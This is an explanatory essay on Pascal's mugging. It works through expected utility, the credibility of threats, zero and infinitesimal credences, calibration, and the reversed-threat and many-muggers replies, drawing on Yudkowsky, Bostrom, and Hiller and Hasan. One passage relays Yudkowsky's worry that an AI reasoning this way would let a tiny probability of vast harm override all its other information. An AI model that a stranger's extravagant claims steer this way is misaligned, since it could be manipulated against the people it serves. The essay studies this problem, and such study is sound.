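# Can a threat's credibility be told apart from zero, and how should one respond to it?

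## Why does a threat that is almost certainly empty pose a problem?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger claims to have the power to cause something enormous, usually a catastrophe, and asks for a few dollars. His victim thinks the claim is almost certainly false, but she cannot rule it out. The standard theory of rational choice multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so a large enough catastrophe seems to outweigh a few dollars, however unlikely she thinks it is. Most people think she should keep her money. The mistake in the calculation is harder to identify, because the same method gives sensible results for ordinary robbers.

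Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for betting on God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents the wager as a case of infinite value. If eternal life with God is worth infinitely much, any probability of God's existence above zero is enough to justify the bet. A critic of the wager can object that infinite values cause trouble for decision theory in general. That objection doesn't apply to Pascal's mugging, because its stakes are finite.

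### An ordinary robbery

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. According to the same entry, that person should, roughly, be willing to pay up to 80 dollars for a ticket that returns 100 dollars if the claim is true. Even at a credence of 1 in 10,000, the ticket is worth one cent.

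The other concept is expected utility. Utility measures how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing, and an act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 for him whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is 4 and he should take the umbrella. The probabilities are conditional on the act, meaning that they are the chances of each outcome if he performs that act. This hardly matters for umbrellas, since carrying one does not change the weather, but it matters a great deal for threats, because a threat is meant to make the outcome depend on what the victim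 does.

Suppose a man with one hand in his coat pocket stops a woman in the street and demands her wallet, which holds $100. She thinks there is a 5% chance he will shoot her if she refuses and a 1% chance if she complies, and she counts being shot as a loss of $1,000,000. Refusing has an expected cost of 5% of $1,000,000, or $50,000. Complying has an expected cost of $100 plus 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,100. This is much lower, so she should hand over the wallet.

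In general, let c be the cost of complying and H the threatened harm. Let p be the probability of the harm if she refuses and q its probability if she complies. Refusing has an expected cost of p × H, and complying has an expected cost of c + q × H. Complying therefore has the higher expected utility when

(p − q) × H > c.

The difference in risk, p − q, is 4% in the robbery, and 4% of a million dollars is $40,000, far more than the wallet holds.

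Whether the victim should pay depends on how much paying reduces her risk of being shot. If she faces a 50% chance of being shot whatever she does, paying doesn't help, and she may as well keep her 100 dollars. With these stakes, she should pay whenever paying reduces the risk by more than 100 divided by 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, so it can make sense to hand over her wallet even if she is almost certain that the man has no gun in his pocket.

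(Dollars stand in for utility here only for convenience. As Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738, the same sum is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, and a victim who needs her last 100 dollars for medicine should enter a larger c.)

### The parts of a credible threat

The woman's two percentages depend on her judgments of the robber's power to do harm (whether he has a loaded gun in his pocket), his will to do it (whether he would fire if she refused), and his restraint (whether he would let her go once he had the wallet). A threat's credibility is the credence that the person making it has all three.

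She could have reached the figures in the example as follows. She thinks it 20% likely that the robber has a loaded gun and, if he does, 25% likely that he would shoot someone who refused. Multiplying these gives the original 5%. She expects four in five of the robbers who would do that to spare a victim who pays, so the threat's credibility is 4%. The remaining 1% is the chance that he would shoot her whatever she does.

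The threat's credibility equals the difference in risk only because she has left out a fourth kind of robber, one who shoots his victims only if they pay. If she had given this reversed threat a credence of 1%, the risk of complying would have risen to 2% and the difference in risk would have fallen to 3%. The omission is harmless in a street robbery, because a man who wants wallets has little reason to shoot the people who hand them over, but it may not be harmless elsewhere.

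Scholars of international politics have used much the same division. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observed that a state needs only military capability to fight abroad, but to persuade others that it would fight, it must also have intentions and convey them. He also argued that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the unspoken assurance that the gunman will hold his fire if the other person stops. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested this idea on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary dispute with China. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when they believed both the threat and the assurance. Making China more powerful in the story made its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. These are survey answers rather than decisions by governments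 under pressure, but they suggest that people consider what will happen if they give in, and that a threatener's strength can make its assurances harder to believe.

Ransomware shows what happens when only the assurance is missing. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that coercion often fails because targets expect punishment even if they comply, and he applies the idea to the WannaCry attack of May 2017 in the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*. Hackers with links to North Korea encrypted the files on some 230,000 computers and demanded 300 to 600 dollars for each. Nobody could doubt their power or their will, since the files were already locked. But victims doubted that paying would unlock them, and rightly, because the hackers made little effort to restore anything. After a week only about 300 victims had paid. Some of the others may have had back-up copies,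 so the low number can't be attributed to the missing assurance alone. Baltimore offers clearer evidence, since its mayor refused to pay a ransom of 76,000 dollars in 2019 partly because nothing guaranteed that the city would get its files back.

### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 deaths

A robber can at worst kill his victim and perhaps a few bystanders, so she can refuse him once she thinks refusing adds little enough to the risk. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007), the blog post that gave the problem its name, removes this limit on the harm. In it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the far larger world in which it runs.

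The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, uses a notation by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Each added arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. Even that number has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

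By the same inequality, paying would have the higher expected utility whenever the difference in risk exceeded 5 divided by 3^^^^3, even if each death counted as a loss of only one dollar. The corresponding threshold for the robber was 1 in 10,000. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

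Yudkowsky argued that the victim's credence in the threat would not be small enough to offset the harm, at least if the victim reasons by Solomonoff induction. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis's starting probability falls as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it grows. A world containing the mugger's powers needs a long program, so it starts with a very low probability. But a few symbols are enough to specify 3^^^^3 victims, so the mugger can make the harm grow much faster than this method makes its probability shrink. Someone who assigns credences in another way need not accept the argument.

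Yudkowsky expected a person to laugh the mugger off, but he worried that an artificial intelligence that actually calculated this way would let the tiny probability override all its other information. He did not think the calculation was right. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he said he had no satisfactory solution.

Several readers disputed the set-up in the comments beneath the post. One asked whether anybody would give money to a mugger whose gun probably isn't loaded, and whether the mugger from outside the Matrix was fundamentally different. Plenty of sensible people would pay the mugger with the gun, and the inequality explains why they are right to. To justify refusing the mugger from outside the Matrix, a victim must identify a difference between the two cases other than the size of the numbers, or explain why size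 should matter in this way.

### Bostrom's mugger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known form in a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In it, a mugger meets Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and threatens to shoot him. Pascal points out that the mugger has no gun, so the threat fails. The mugger then offers to bring back twice the wallet's value tomorrow, or ten times its value, if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines. When pressed for a number, he puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, and the mugger responds by offering 2,000 times the contents of the wallet.

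Pascal has a sound answer to this: his credence falls as the promised return grows. His wallet holds 10 livres. He might see a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back, but his credence in a return of 20,000 livres is much lower, and he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

The mugger avoids this by changing what he offers and the order of his questions. He now claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who has magical powers to grant any finite amount of money or happiness. Pascal puts his credence in these powers at 1 in a quadrillion. Before naming a prize, the mugger asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. He has now committed himself to the same figure for all possible promises, so he can no longer lower it when he hears the offer.

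Pascal agrees that the contents of his wallet are worth one happy day to him. At a credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion, a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be worth exactly one day, and the trade would be fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected gain is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the day Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

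Bostrom's Pascal counts 2,000 happy days as exactly twice as good as 1,000, puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, and has no aversion to risk. These assumptions make him easier to persuade. If additional days eventually added little value for him, the mugger would have to offer more, and if their total value had a low enough limit, he might refuse every offer. But the dialogue doesn't require infinite value, and its credences, unlike Yudkowsky's, are small numbers that a person can write down.

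Bostrom's mugger makes a promise, while Yudkowsky's makes a threat. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev treats promises and threats as conditional moves in *National Security Strategy* (2014), and the expected-value calculation is the same for both. If the mugger had threatened to take away 1,000 quadrillion happy days from Pascal, and paying lowered the risk by 1 in 10 quadrillion, Pascal would again have gained 99 days on average by paying. A policy of giving in to threats has consequences that a policy of accepting offers does not, but the calculation for a single encounter leaves them out.

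However, the inequality needs two probabilities, one for if the victim pays and one for if the victim refuses, and each story considers only one. Pascal states how likely the reward is if he pays, but neither he nor his mugger asks how likely it is if he keeps his wallet, so the calculation treats that probability as zero. Yudkowsky's mugger invites his victim to think about what happens if she refuses, but not about what happens if she pays.

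There are two common arguments for refusing to pay. The first is that anyone who gives some weight to the threat must also give weight to the opposite possibility, that paying will lead to the harm, and the two cancel out. The second is that people ignore possibilities this remote every day because some probabilities are "just too small to care about", as *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) puts the intuition.

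## Can a threat have a credibility of exactly zero?

Neither argument would be necessary if the victim could set the threat's credibility at exactly zero. Zero times 3^^^^3 deaths is zero, so by the ordinary calculation she should keep her five dollars. But setting the credibility at zero has other consequences that are hard to accept.

### Why zero seems too low

In philosophy, "regularity" is the principle that only impossible claims may receive a credence of zero. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a survey of the utilities and probabilities in Pascal's wager, Hájek and Jackson remark that "open-minded" would be a more evocative name.

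The mugger's story is absurd, but it doesn't contradict itself. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Its Pascal worries that the mugger will promise him a round square chocolate cake, and a credence of zero would be appropriate for that promise because such a cake is impossible. The mugger then agrees to promise only what is possible, so Pascal can no longer give impossibility as his reason for a credence of zero.

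The main reason for accepting regularity comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence. Let T be the claim that the threat is genuine and E a new piece of evidence. Then

P(T given E) = P(E given T) × P(T) / P(E).

If P(T) is zero, P(T | E) is also zero for any E that had some chance of happening, no matter how well T would explain E.

Suppose that after the victim refuses, the mugger snaps his fingers and every building in the street rises a metre into the air and settles again. Say she thinks this sight is a trillion times more probable if he has his powers than if he doesn't. This figure, the likelihood ratio, multiplies her odds. If her credence started at 10^-15, her odds rise to about 1 in 1,000, and she should now be worried. If it started at zero, it stays there, and she has to blame a drug or a hallucination even if he repeats the trick every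 night for a year.

Cook (2008), in *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell*, gives a milder case, in which a drunk correctly predicts ten coin tosses out of ten. Someone who thought it very unlikely that the drunk could predict coin tosses should then think it somewhat less unlikely, but someone who thought it impossible will never change his mind, however long the drunk keeps succeeding.

The statistician Dennis Lindley named the ban on such credences Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* states that one should give a probability of 0 only to claims that logic can show to be false, and 1 only to those it can show to be true. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. Even an army of astronauts carrying samples of the cheese could not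 persuade someone who had initially given the claim a probability of 0. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley 1980), he cautiously called zero probabilities "in a sense, unreasonable".

Yudkowsky dropped the exception for logic. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* he converts probabilities into odds and then takes logarithms, so that every tenfold change in the odds counts as 10 decibels. A credence of 0.0001 is then about −40 decibels. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 20, which gives −20 decibels, or a credence of about 0.01. Zero lies at minus infinity on this scale, so no finite amount of counterevidence can bring anyone down to it. His proposal conflicts with standard probability theory, which requires the probabilities of a complete list of possibilities to add up to 1, and he conceded that mathematicians would have to derive some theorems again. Whether or not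 he is right, Lindley's weaker rule already forbids the victim from assigning zero, because the mugger's powers are not a question of logic.

### Possible events with probability zero

Standard probability theory, however, often violates regularity. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian Regularity*, gives the example of an infinitely thin dart hitting one exact point on a board. If all the points are equally likely, none can have a positive probability, since the probabilities of enough points would add up to more than 1. Yet the dart lands somewhere, so an event with a probability of zero happens on every throw. Hájek and Jackson use the example of a radium atom that decays at exactly noon.

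Unlike some of the dart's landing points, a mugger's threat can always be given a positive credence. We have to assign zero to some landing points because there are uncountably many of them, too many for any list. But a mugger has to state his threat in a finite number of words, so someone could list every threat that can be put into words, starting with the shortest, and give them credences of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which never add up to more than 1/2. A victim who chooses zero anyway has to defend that choice on her evidence. Hájek and Jackson make a similar point about an atheist who thinks God is possible but assigns him a probability of zero. The atheist's credence is mathematically permissible but may still be dogmatic.

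One commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post about Bostrom's version, makes a more practical argument. The commenter insists that people must give zero probability to anyone having the power to produce unlimited value, because otherwise they "get money-pumped, and lose". A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that together are certain to leave her poorer. The mugger's victim is only almost certain to lose, so this isn't strictly a money pump, but she could still lose everything she owns to one stranger after another telling the same story.

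This gives her a reason to stop paying but not a reason to think the story impossible, since a belief can harm the person who holds it and still be true. Another commenter in the same discussion objected that a person who ruled out very large amounts of value could never come to believe in them, whatever the evidence. Others suggested that she keep her positive credence but ignore it when deciding.

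### Infinitesimal, imprecise and undefined credences

Some philosophers have tried to keep regularity by adding new numbers. An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, so it is smaller than 10^-15, 10^-20 and anything else that one could write in this way. If the victim's credence is infinitesimal, any finite harm multiplied by it is still infinitesimal, and she should keep her five dollars. (Pascal's wager is harder to escape like this, because its reward is infinite and the product depends on which infinity and which infinitesimal one multiplies.)

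An infinitesimal credence has a drawback when the buildings rise. It stays infinitesimal after evidence with a likelihood ratio of a trillion, or any other finite number. The victim has avoided assigning zero, but this evidence can no more persuade her than if she had.

Philosophers also disagree about whether infinitesimals save regularity in general. Timothy Williamson argued that they don't, using the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads should also be x, since this too is an endless run of fair tosses. But the full run needs an extra head at the start, which halves its probability, so x must equal half of x, which means x is zero. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replied that, with infinitesimals, Williamson is wrong to assume that starting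 one toss later makes no difference to the probability. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments*, discusses a separate objection, pressed by Pruss and others, that however many new numbers one adds, some possibilities in a large enough set will still have probability zero.

A credence may also be imprecise, meaning that a range of numbers represents it better than any single number. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries this, with a range from one in 10 quadrillion down to "infinitesimally above zero". Suppose the bottom of the range is zero. Paying then has an expected value between minus 1 and plus 99 days, using the figures in Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal needs a further rule to decide whether to pay. A natural one for a cautious person is to judge each act by its worst expected value in the range. Paying then scores minus 1 and refusing scores 0, so he keeps his wallet.

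The same rule, which judges each act by its worst case, recommends giving in to threats. If the mugger threatens to take away 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and Pascal considers only that threat, his expected loss from refusing is anywhere between 0 and 100 days, while by paying he loses only 1. The rule therefore tells him to pay. A cautious person whose range of credences reaches down to zero will turn down extravagant promises but still give in to extravagant threats. A more permissive rule would let him choose any act that some credence in the range supports, so he could either refuse or pay.

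Defenders of regularity can also object to the range, on the grounds that if a possible claim must not have a credence of zero, its range must not include zero either. Hájek and Jackson note that an infinitesimal could replace the zero, though this brings back the difficulties with infinitesimals.

The last option is to have no credence at all. Without a probability there is nothing to multiply the harm by, so expected utility can't support either paying or refusing. Masrani, in *The Credence Assumption*, argues that nobody has to attach a number to every uncertain claim, and points out that no law of physics requires people to represent their uncertainty by a single value. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger calls this kind of refusal ad hoc and asks which other claims Pascal would decline to judge, and why. The woman facing a robber has to estimate the chance that his gun is loaded,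 so if she may decline to estimate the credibility of the man from outside the Matrix, she needs a principle that separates the two cases.

### Can anyone tell 10^-15 from 10^-20?

Regularity rules out a single number, zero. It doesn't say which of the remaining numbers is right, and for the victim this can be the more important question. At a credence of 10^-15, the offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 1,000 days. At 10^-20 the expected value is a hundredth of a day, and the wallet is worth more. (Against 3^^^^3 deaths the difference hardly matters, since the calculation favors paying at either figure.)

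Lindley proposed a way to give credences a practical meaning. Suppose a person can choose between two gambles for the same prize. She wins the first if a claim is true, and the second if she draws a white ball from an urn of black and white balls. Her credence in the claim is the proportion of white balls at which she is indifferent between the gambles. This works for the chance of rain. For the mugger's threat, she would have to decide whether betting on the threat is as good as drawing from an urn with one white ball in a quadrillion or from an urn with one in 100,000 quadrillion, and it's doubtful that anybody could do more than guess.

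She also could not check her guess against experience. The usual test of credences is calibration. If a person is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which they give a credence of 0.8 turn out to be true. *Infinite Certainty* (de Blanc 2008) quotes Yudkowsky applying this test to a confidence of 99.99%. To deserve that confidence, one should be able to make 10,000 independent statements of the same kind and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky doubted that people could do this even for statements as safe as "53 is a prime number".

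The same test for 10^-15 would take about 3 quadrillion statements. Someone with a real error rate of 10^-15 would average three mistakes in that many and have a 5% chance of making none, so a perfect score would be reasonable evidence that her error rate was lower. At one statement per second, without sleep, she would finish in about 95 million years. An 80-year lifetime is long enough for 2.5 billion statements, enough to check credences down to roughly one in a billion.

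Counting past muggers' empty threats doesn't bring a threat's credibility to zero either. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has never happened in n trials as 1 in n + 2. After a million empty threats, the estimate would still be about one in a million.

People do handle smaller probabilities than these when they understand the process that produces them. Fifty heads in a row from a fair coin has a probability of about 10^-15, and 66 heads in a row has a probability of about 10^-20. Anyone can tell these apart because both can be calculated from the number of flips. We have no comparable way to calculate the probability that someone has magic powers from outside the Matrix. Even the coin figures hold only if the coin is fair, and Hiller and Hasan's Pascal says that after fifty heads he would start to wonder whether he was crazy or living in a faulty simulation.

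### The chance that the argument is wrong

Pascal's suspicion applies to any very small probability that somebody has calculated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is

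P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate, so the report's figure barely affects the total.

One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also discuss the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. A key analysis in its safety report put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis has around 30 steps, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a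 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Part of the evidence for safety was that the Earth and other bodies had survived similar natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would exist to observe it. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw revealed no greater danger.

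Even so, people quote much smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, though physicists had published no figure. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses similar estimates by internet commenters. It observes that an argument someone trusts only to 99% can lower their credence by a factor of about 100 at most, however small the probability it gives.

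Ord and colleagues accept that an unknown error could just as easily have made a middling probability too high as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion could be far too low and only very slightly too high. They also apply the argument to their own reasoning, and conclude that even if there is a 90% chance that this reasoning is wrong, the report's one in a billion should still become about one in 10 million.

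So suppose a victim has reasoned her way to a credence of 10^-20, and her reasoning has one chance in 1,000 of being unsound. She can keep that figure only if the threat would have a credibility below 10^-17 even when her reasoning fails, and she can't get this second figure from the same reasoning. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for several independent arguments, since they are unlikely to all be flawed. The mugger's story makes this difficult, because if our world were a computer simulation, her arguments from physics and from everyday experience might all fail together.

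She can reasonably reply that the mugger's story is like one ticket in a lottery, among an enormous number of equally strange stories, and that she started with a tiny credence rather than arguing herself down to it. A ticket in a lottery with a billion players has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that doubts about how the lottery works don't raise that figure, because a rigged lottery is no more likely to favor this ticket than any other. But she has to judge how many rival stories there are and whether they deserve equal treatment, and she can't be sure of either to twenty decimal places.

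The possibility of error therefore undermines confidence in any particular near-zero figure. It doesn't by itself give her a reason to pay, because whether she should pay depends on the difference in risk between refusing and complying. Suppose she calculates a risk of 10^-20 for both, then adds one in a million to each for the chance that she has misunderstood the world. Each risk is now about 100 trillion times larger, but the difference between them is still zero. If the allowance for error should be slightly larger for one option, the formula doesn't show which.

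Ord and colleagues ask whether their argument would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out a disastrous result. They answer that because no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it, so the expected losses balance. A particle collider is different because physicists can describe how its collisions might produce something dangerous, and leaving the machine off produces no collisions. The mugger's demand is harder to classify. He has described a mechanism that would kill people if the victim refuses, but she has only his word for it, and if his strange physics might be true, so might a physics in which giving him five dollars causes the deaths.

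## Does taking the threat seriously mean taking its opposite seriously?

The reversed threat, in which the mugger kills people only if the victim pays, is no more self-contradictory than the original, so regularity requires her to give it a positive credence too. It is harder to say how large that credence should be. If it equals her credence in the original threat, the deaths count equally against paying and refusing, so she should keep her five dollars. If the two credences differ even slightly, a large enough harm makes that difference an overwhelming reason to pay or to refuse.

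### From many gods to a keyboard

Critics of Pascal's wager have long made a similar argument about God. In the eighteenth century, Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. If a small chance of the Christian heaven justifies Christian faith, a small chance of the Muslim paradise justifies Muslim faith, and the wager gives no way to choose between them. Philosophers now call this the many-gods objection. In 1966, James Cargile showed how easily one can add to the list of gods. For every real number, there might be a god who values contemplating that number above all other activities. In a 1972 article on the wager's logic, Ian Hacking held that Pascal's reasoning was valid but that its premises were weak, such as the assumption that the only alternatives are Pascal's God and no god.

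Diderot's imam doesn't give anyone a reason to be an atheist, though. A person who accepts the wager and then hears about Islam has to decide which religion to adopt, but she still has a reason to adopt one. Similarly, if a second mugger made the same threat over the same five dollars, the victim would have to decide whom to pay, but she would be no better off keeping the money. To defend keeping it, she needs a possibility in which she is rewarded for not paying. *Pascal's Mugging* includes a possibility of this kind for the wager, a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven.

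A commenter in the thread beneath that post couldn't see why many gods should neutralize the wager. He imagined a gambling table where choosing 1 wins a lottery ticket and choosing 0 loses. Other tables give out tickets too, he argued, but that is no reason to choose 0 at this one. He was right about the other tables, but Professor God gives out tickets at the same table, to the people who choose 0.

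Yudkowsky thought that the many possible gods easily defeated the original wager because its rewards are infinite. By the usual rules, any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility, so belief and unbelief have equal expected utility even if Professor God is a trillion times less likely than Pascal's God. But philosophers disagree about those rules. Hájek and Jackson describe a choice between a 0.1 chance and a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward. The usual rules rank the two equally, yet the 0.9 chance is clearly better. If probabilities still matter when the stakes are infinite, a critic of the wager also has to say how likely Professor God is.

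Probabilities matter when the stakes are finite. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, Tom McCabe asked why withholding the five dollars should make the deaths more likely rather than less. He wrote that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP could cause a near-infinity of death and suffering if machine overlords had programmed our world strangely enough. He typed them anyway, because he knew of no reason to connect those keystrokes with deaths rather than with lives saved.

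Hájek and Jackson also give a version without the mugger, in which one picks a random person in a stadium crowd. There is a tiny chance that this person has the powers Bostrom's mugger claimed and would richly reward anyone who handed over a wallet. If only that chance mattered, one should hand this stranger a wallet, and then do the same with the next stranger. But there is also some chance that the stranger would respond to the gift by inflicting a vast number of days of misery.

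### Four hypotheses

The victim can sort the possibilities by whether the harm would follow if she refused and whether it would follow if she complied.

| Hypothesis | Harm if she refuses? | Harm if she complies? | Her credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat | Yes | No | a |
| The reversed threat | No | Yes | b |
| Harm either way | Yes | Yes | d |
| No harm | No | No | 1 − a − b − d |

Here a is the threat's credibility. Assume that her own choice tells her nothing about which hypothesis is true. If she refuses, the harm follows on the threat and on "harm either way", so its probability is a + d. If she complies, its probability is b + d. The difference in risk is therefore

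(a + d) − (b + d) = a − b.

The chance of harm either way drops out, however large it is, so the rule for complying, (p − q) × H > c, becomes

(a − b) × H > c.

In the street robbery, a was 4%, d was 1% and b was zero, which gives the original difference of 4%.

Someone could make a weak or a strong claim about the reversed threat. The weak claim is that if a is above zero, b is too. The strong claim is that a equals b. Regularity supports the weak claim, but the possibilities cancel only if the strong claim is true. Pointing out that nobody can rule out either possibility therefore doesn't show that they cancel, because it supports only the weak claim.

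Suppose a is 10^-15, the harm H is equivalent to losing 10^20 dollars, and the mugger wants one dollar. The table shows what happens as b varies.

| b as a share of a | Difference in risk, a − b | Expected loss that paying avoids | Should she pay $1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10^-15 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 50% | 5 × 10^-16 | $50,000 | Yes |
| 99% | 10^-17 | $1,000 | Yes |
| 99.999% | 10^-20 | $1 | Either |
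| 100% | 0 | $0 | No |
| 101% | −10^-17 | −$1,000 | No |

If b is 99% of a, she takes the reversed threat almost as seriously as the threat, but refusing still costs her 1,000 dollars in expectation to save one dollar. Refusing is justified only if b is at least 99.999% of a. For Yudkowsky's 3^^^^3 deaths, the two credences would have to agree to far more decimal places than there are atoms in the known universe.

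The harms have to match as well. If a and b were equal but the reversed threat involved only 99% as much harm, paying would again avoid an expected loss of 1,000 dollars.

*Pascal's Mugging* anticipates this difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote that if the probabilities don't cancel exactly, any tiny difference that remains will dominate the decision. He added in the comments that a difference in the other direction would be just as bad. At 101%, the victim should refuse according to the formula, as most people think she should. But the formula agrees with common sense about the five dollars only by luck. By the same formula, she should still refuse if refusing cost her 900 dollars and paying cost her nothing, because she would be avoiding an expected loss of 1,000 dollars.

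### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan defend something close to the strong claim with an argument they call the "many muggers" response, after the many-gods objection. The argument concerns Bostrom's mugger, who offers rewards, but it also applies to threats.

In the dialogue, Pascal is about to hand over his wallet when a stranger appears in the alley, where several of the mugger's associates have gathered. The stranger asks everyone to imagine that Pascal declines the offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and that one of the associates then gives him that many happy days because he declined. The mugger protests that this is outlandish and won't happen. But he has insisted all evening that anything possible deserves a credence above zero, and that includes the stranger's scenario.

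The stranger then asks the mugger for a lower limit on the odds that something equally wonderful will happen if Pascal keeps his wallet, and asks whether that limit is any lower than the odds that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger can only answer that he is standing there and has given his word, and that the rest is idle speculation.

Hiller and Hasan explain the trick in terms of salience. They call a possibility "decision-theoretically salient" when a person took it into account in her decision, either individually or as part of a range of possibilities to which she assigned probabilities. The mugger made a remote reward for paying salient by describing it. Nobody had described the remote rewards for not paying, so Pascal left them out of his calculation.

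The online post *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* suggests stopping the process a step earlier. It proposes that a mugger's mere talk of "3^^^^3 units of disutility" is usually nowhere near enough evidence to bring the hypothesis of such a disaster to one's attention. Hiller and Hasan let Pascal consider the hypothesis, but require him to consider its opposite as well.

Pascal first suggests that the two balance because all events that would overturn the known laws of nature share the same minimum probability. The stranger objects that if two such events are independent, the chance of both happening is lower than the chance of either one, so they can't all have the same probability. Pascal then proposes that each remote outcome of paying is matched by a remote outcome of not paying with the same probability and value. If he hands over his wallet, it might grow wings in the mugger's house and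 land in the mugger's sink. If he keeps it, it might grow wings at home and land in his own sink. Paying makes the wallet more likely to land in the mugger's sink and less likely to land in Pascal's, but as far as Pascal can tell, it doesn't change the chance that the wallet will fly.

The same pairing applies to a threat. We can pair "he kills them because I refused" with "he kills them because I paid". We can also pair "he saves a vast number of people because I paid" with "he saves them because I refused". If the possibilities in each pair cancel out, only the cost of paying is left to consider.

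The mugger accuses Pascal of setting a small probability to zero. Hiller and Hasan deny this, although they use the word "discount". They think it is irrational to ignore a possibility merely because its probability is tiny. Pascal says that when he drives, the greenhouse gases from his car have a slight chance of making the world worse and a slighter chance of making it better. He counts that small risk because harm is more likely than benefit. He may set aside the mugger's reward only because an opposite possibility of equal weight offsets it.

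The mugger then points out that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these is less likely than his keeping his promise. If Pascal may ignore the promise, he can apparently ignore each tiny risk, and therefore the whole risk of being attacked.

The stranger replies that these slices aren't paired with opposites that cancel them, because an attack at each moment is less likely if Pascal moves away than if he stays. Suppose his chance of being attacked within a particular second is 10% if he stays and 1% if he steps back, spread evenly over a quadrillion moments. Each moment then has an attack probability of 10^-16 if he stays and 10^-17 if he steps back. The difference is only 9 × 10^-17 per moment, but over a quadrillion moments it adds up to 9%.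 When remote outcomes really are paired, the difference within each pair is zero, so the total is also zero.

This is a good answer to the slicing objection. It also explains why Pascal can't use the many-muggers response to dismiss an ordinary gunman, whose threat has no equally likely opposite. Whether the response works against other tiny risks depends on the case. Hiller and Hasan discuss Balfour's argument that expected utility theory requires people to devote even their smallest decisions to humanity's long-term well-being. They say their response answers him only to the extent that the tiny risks to future people have symmetrical partners, and they think some do.

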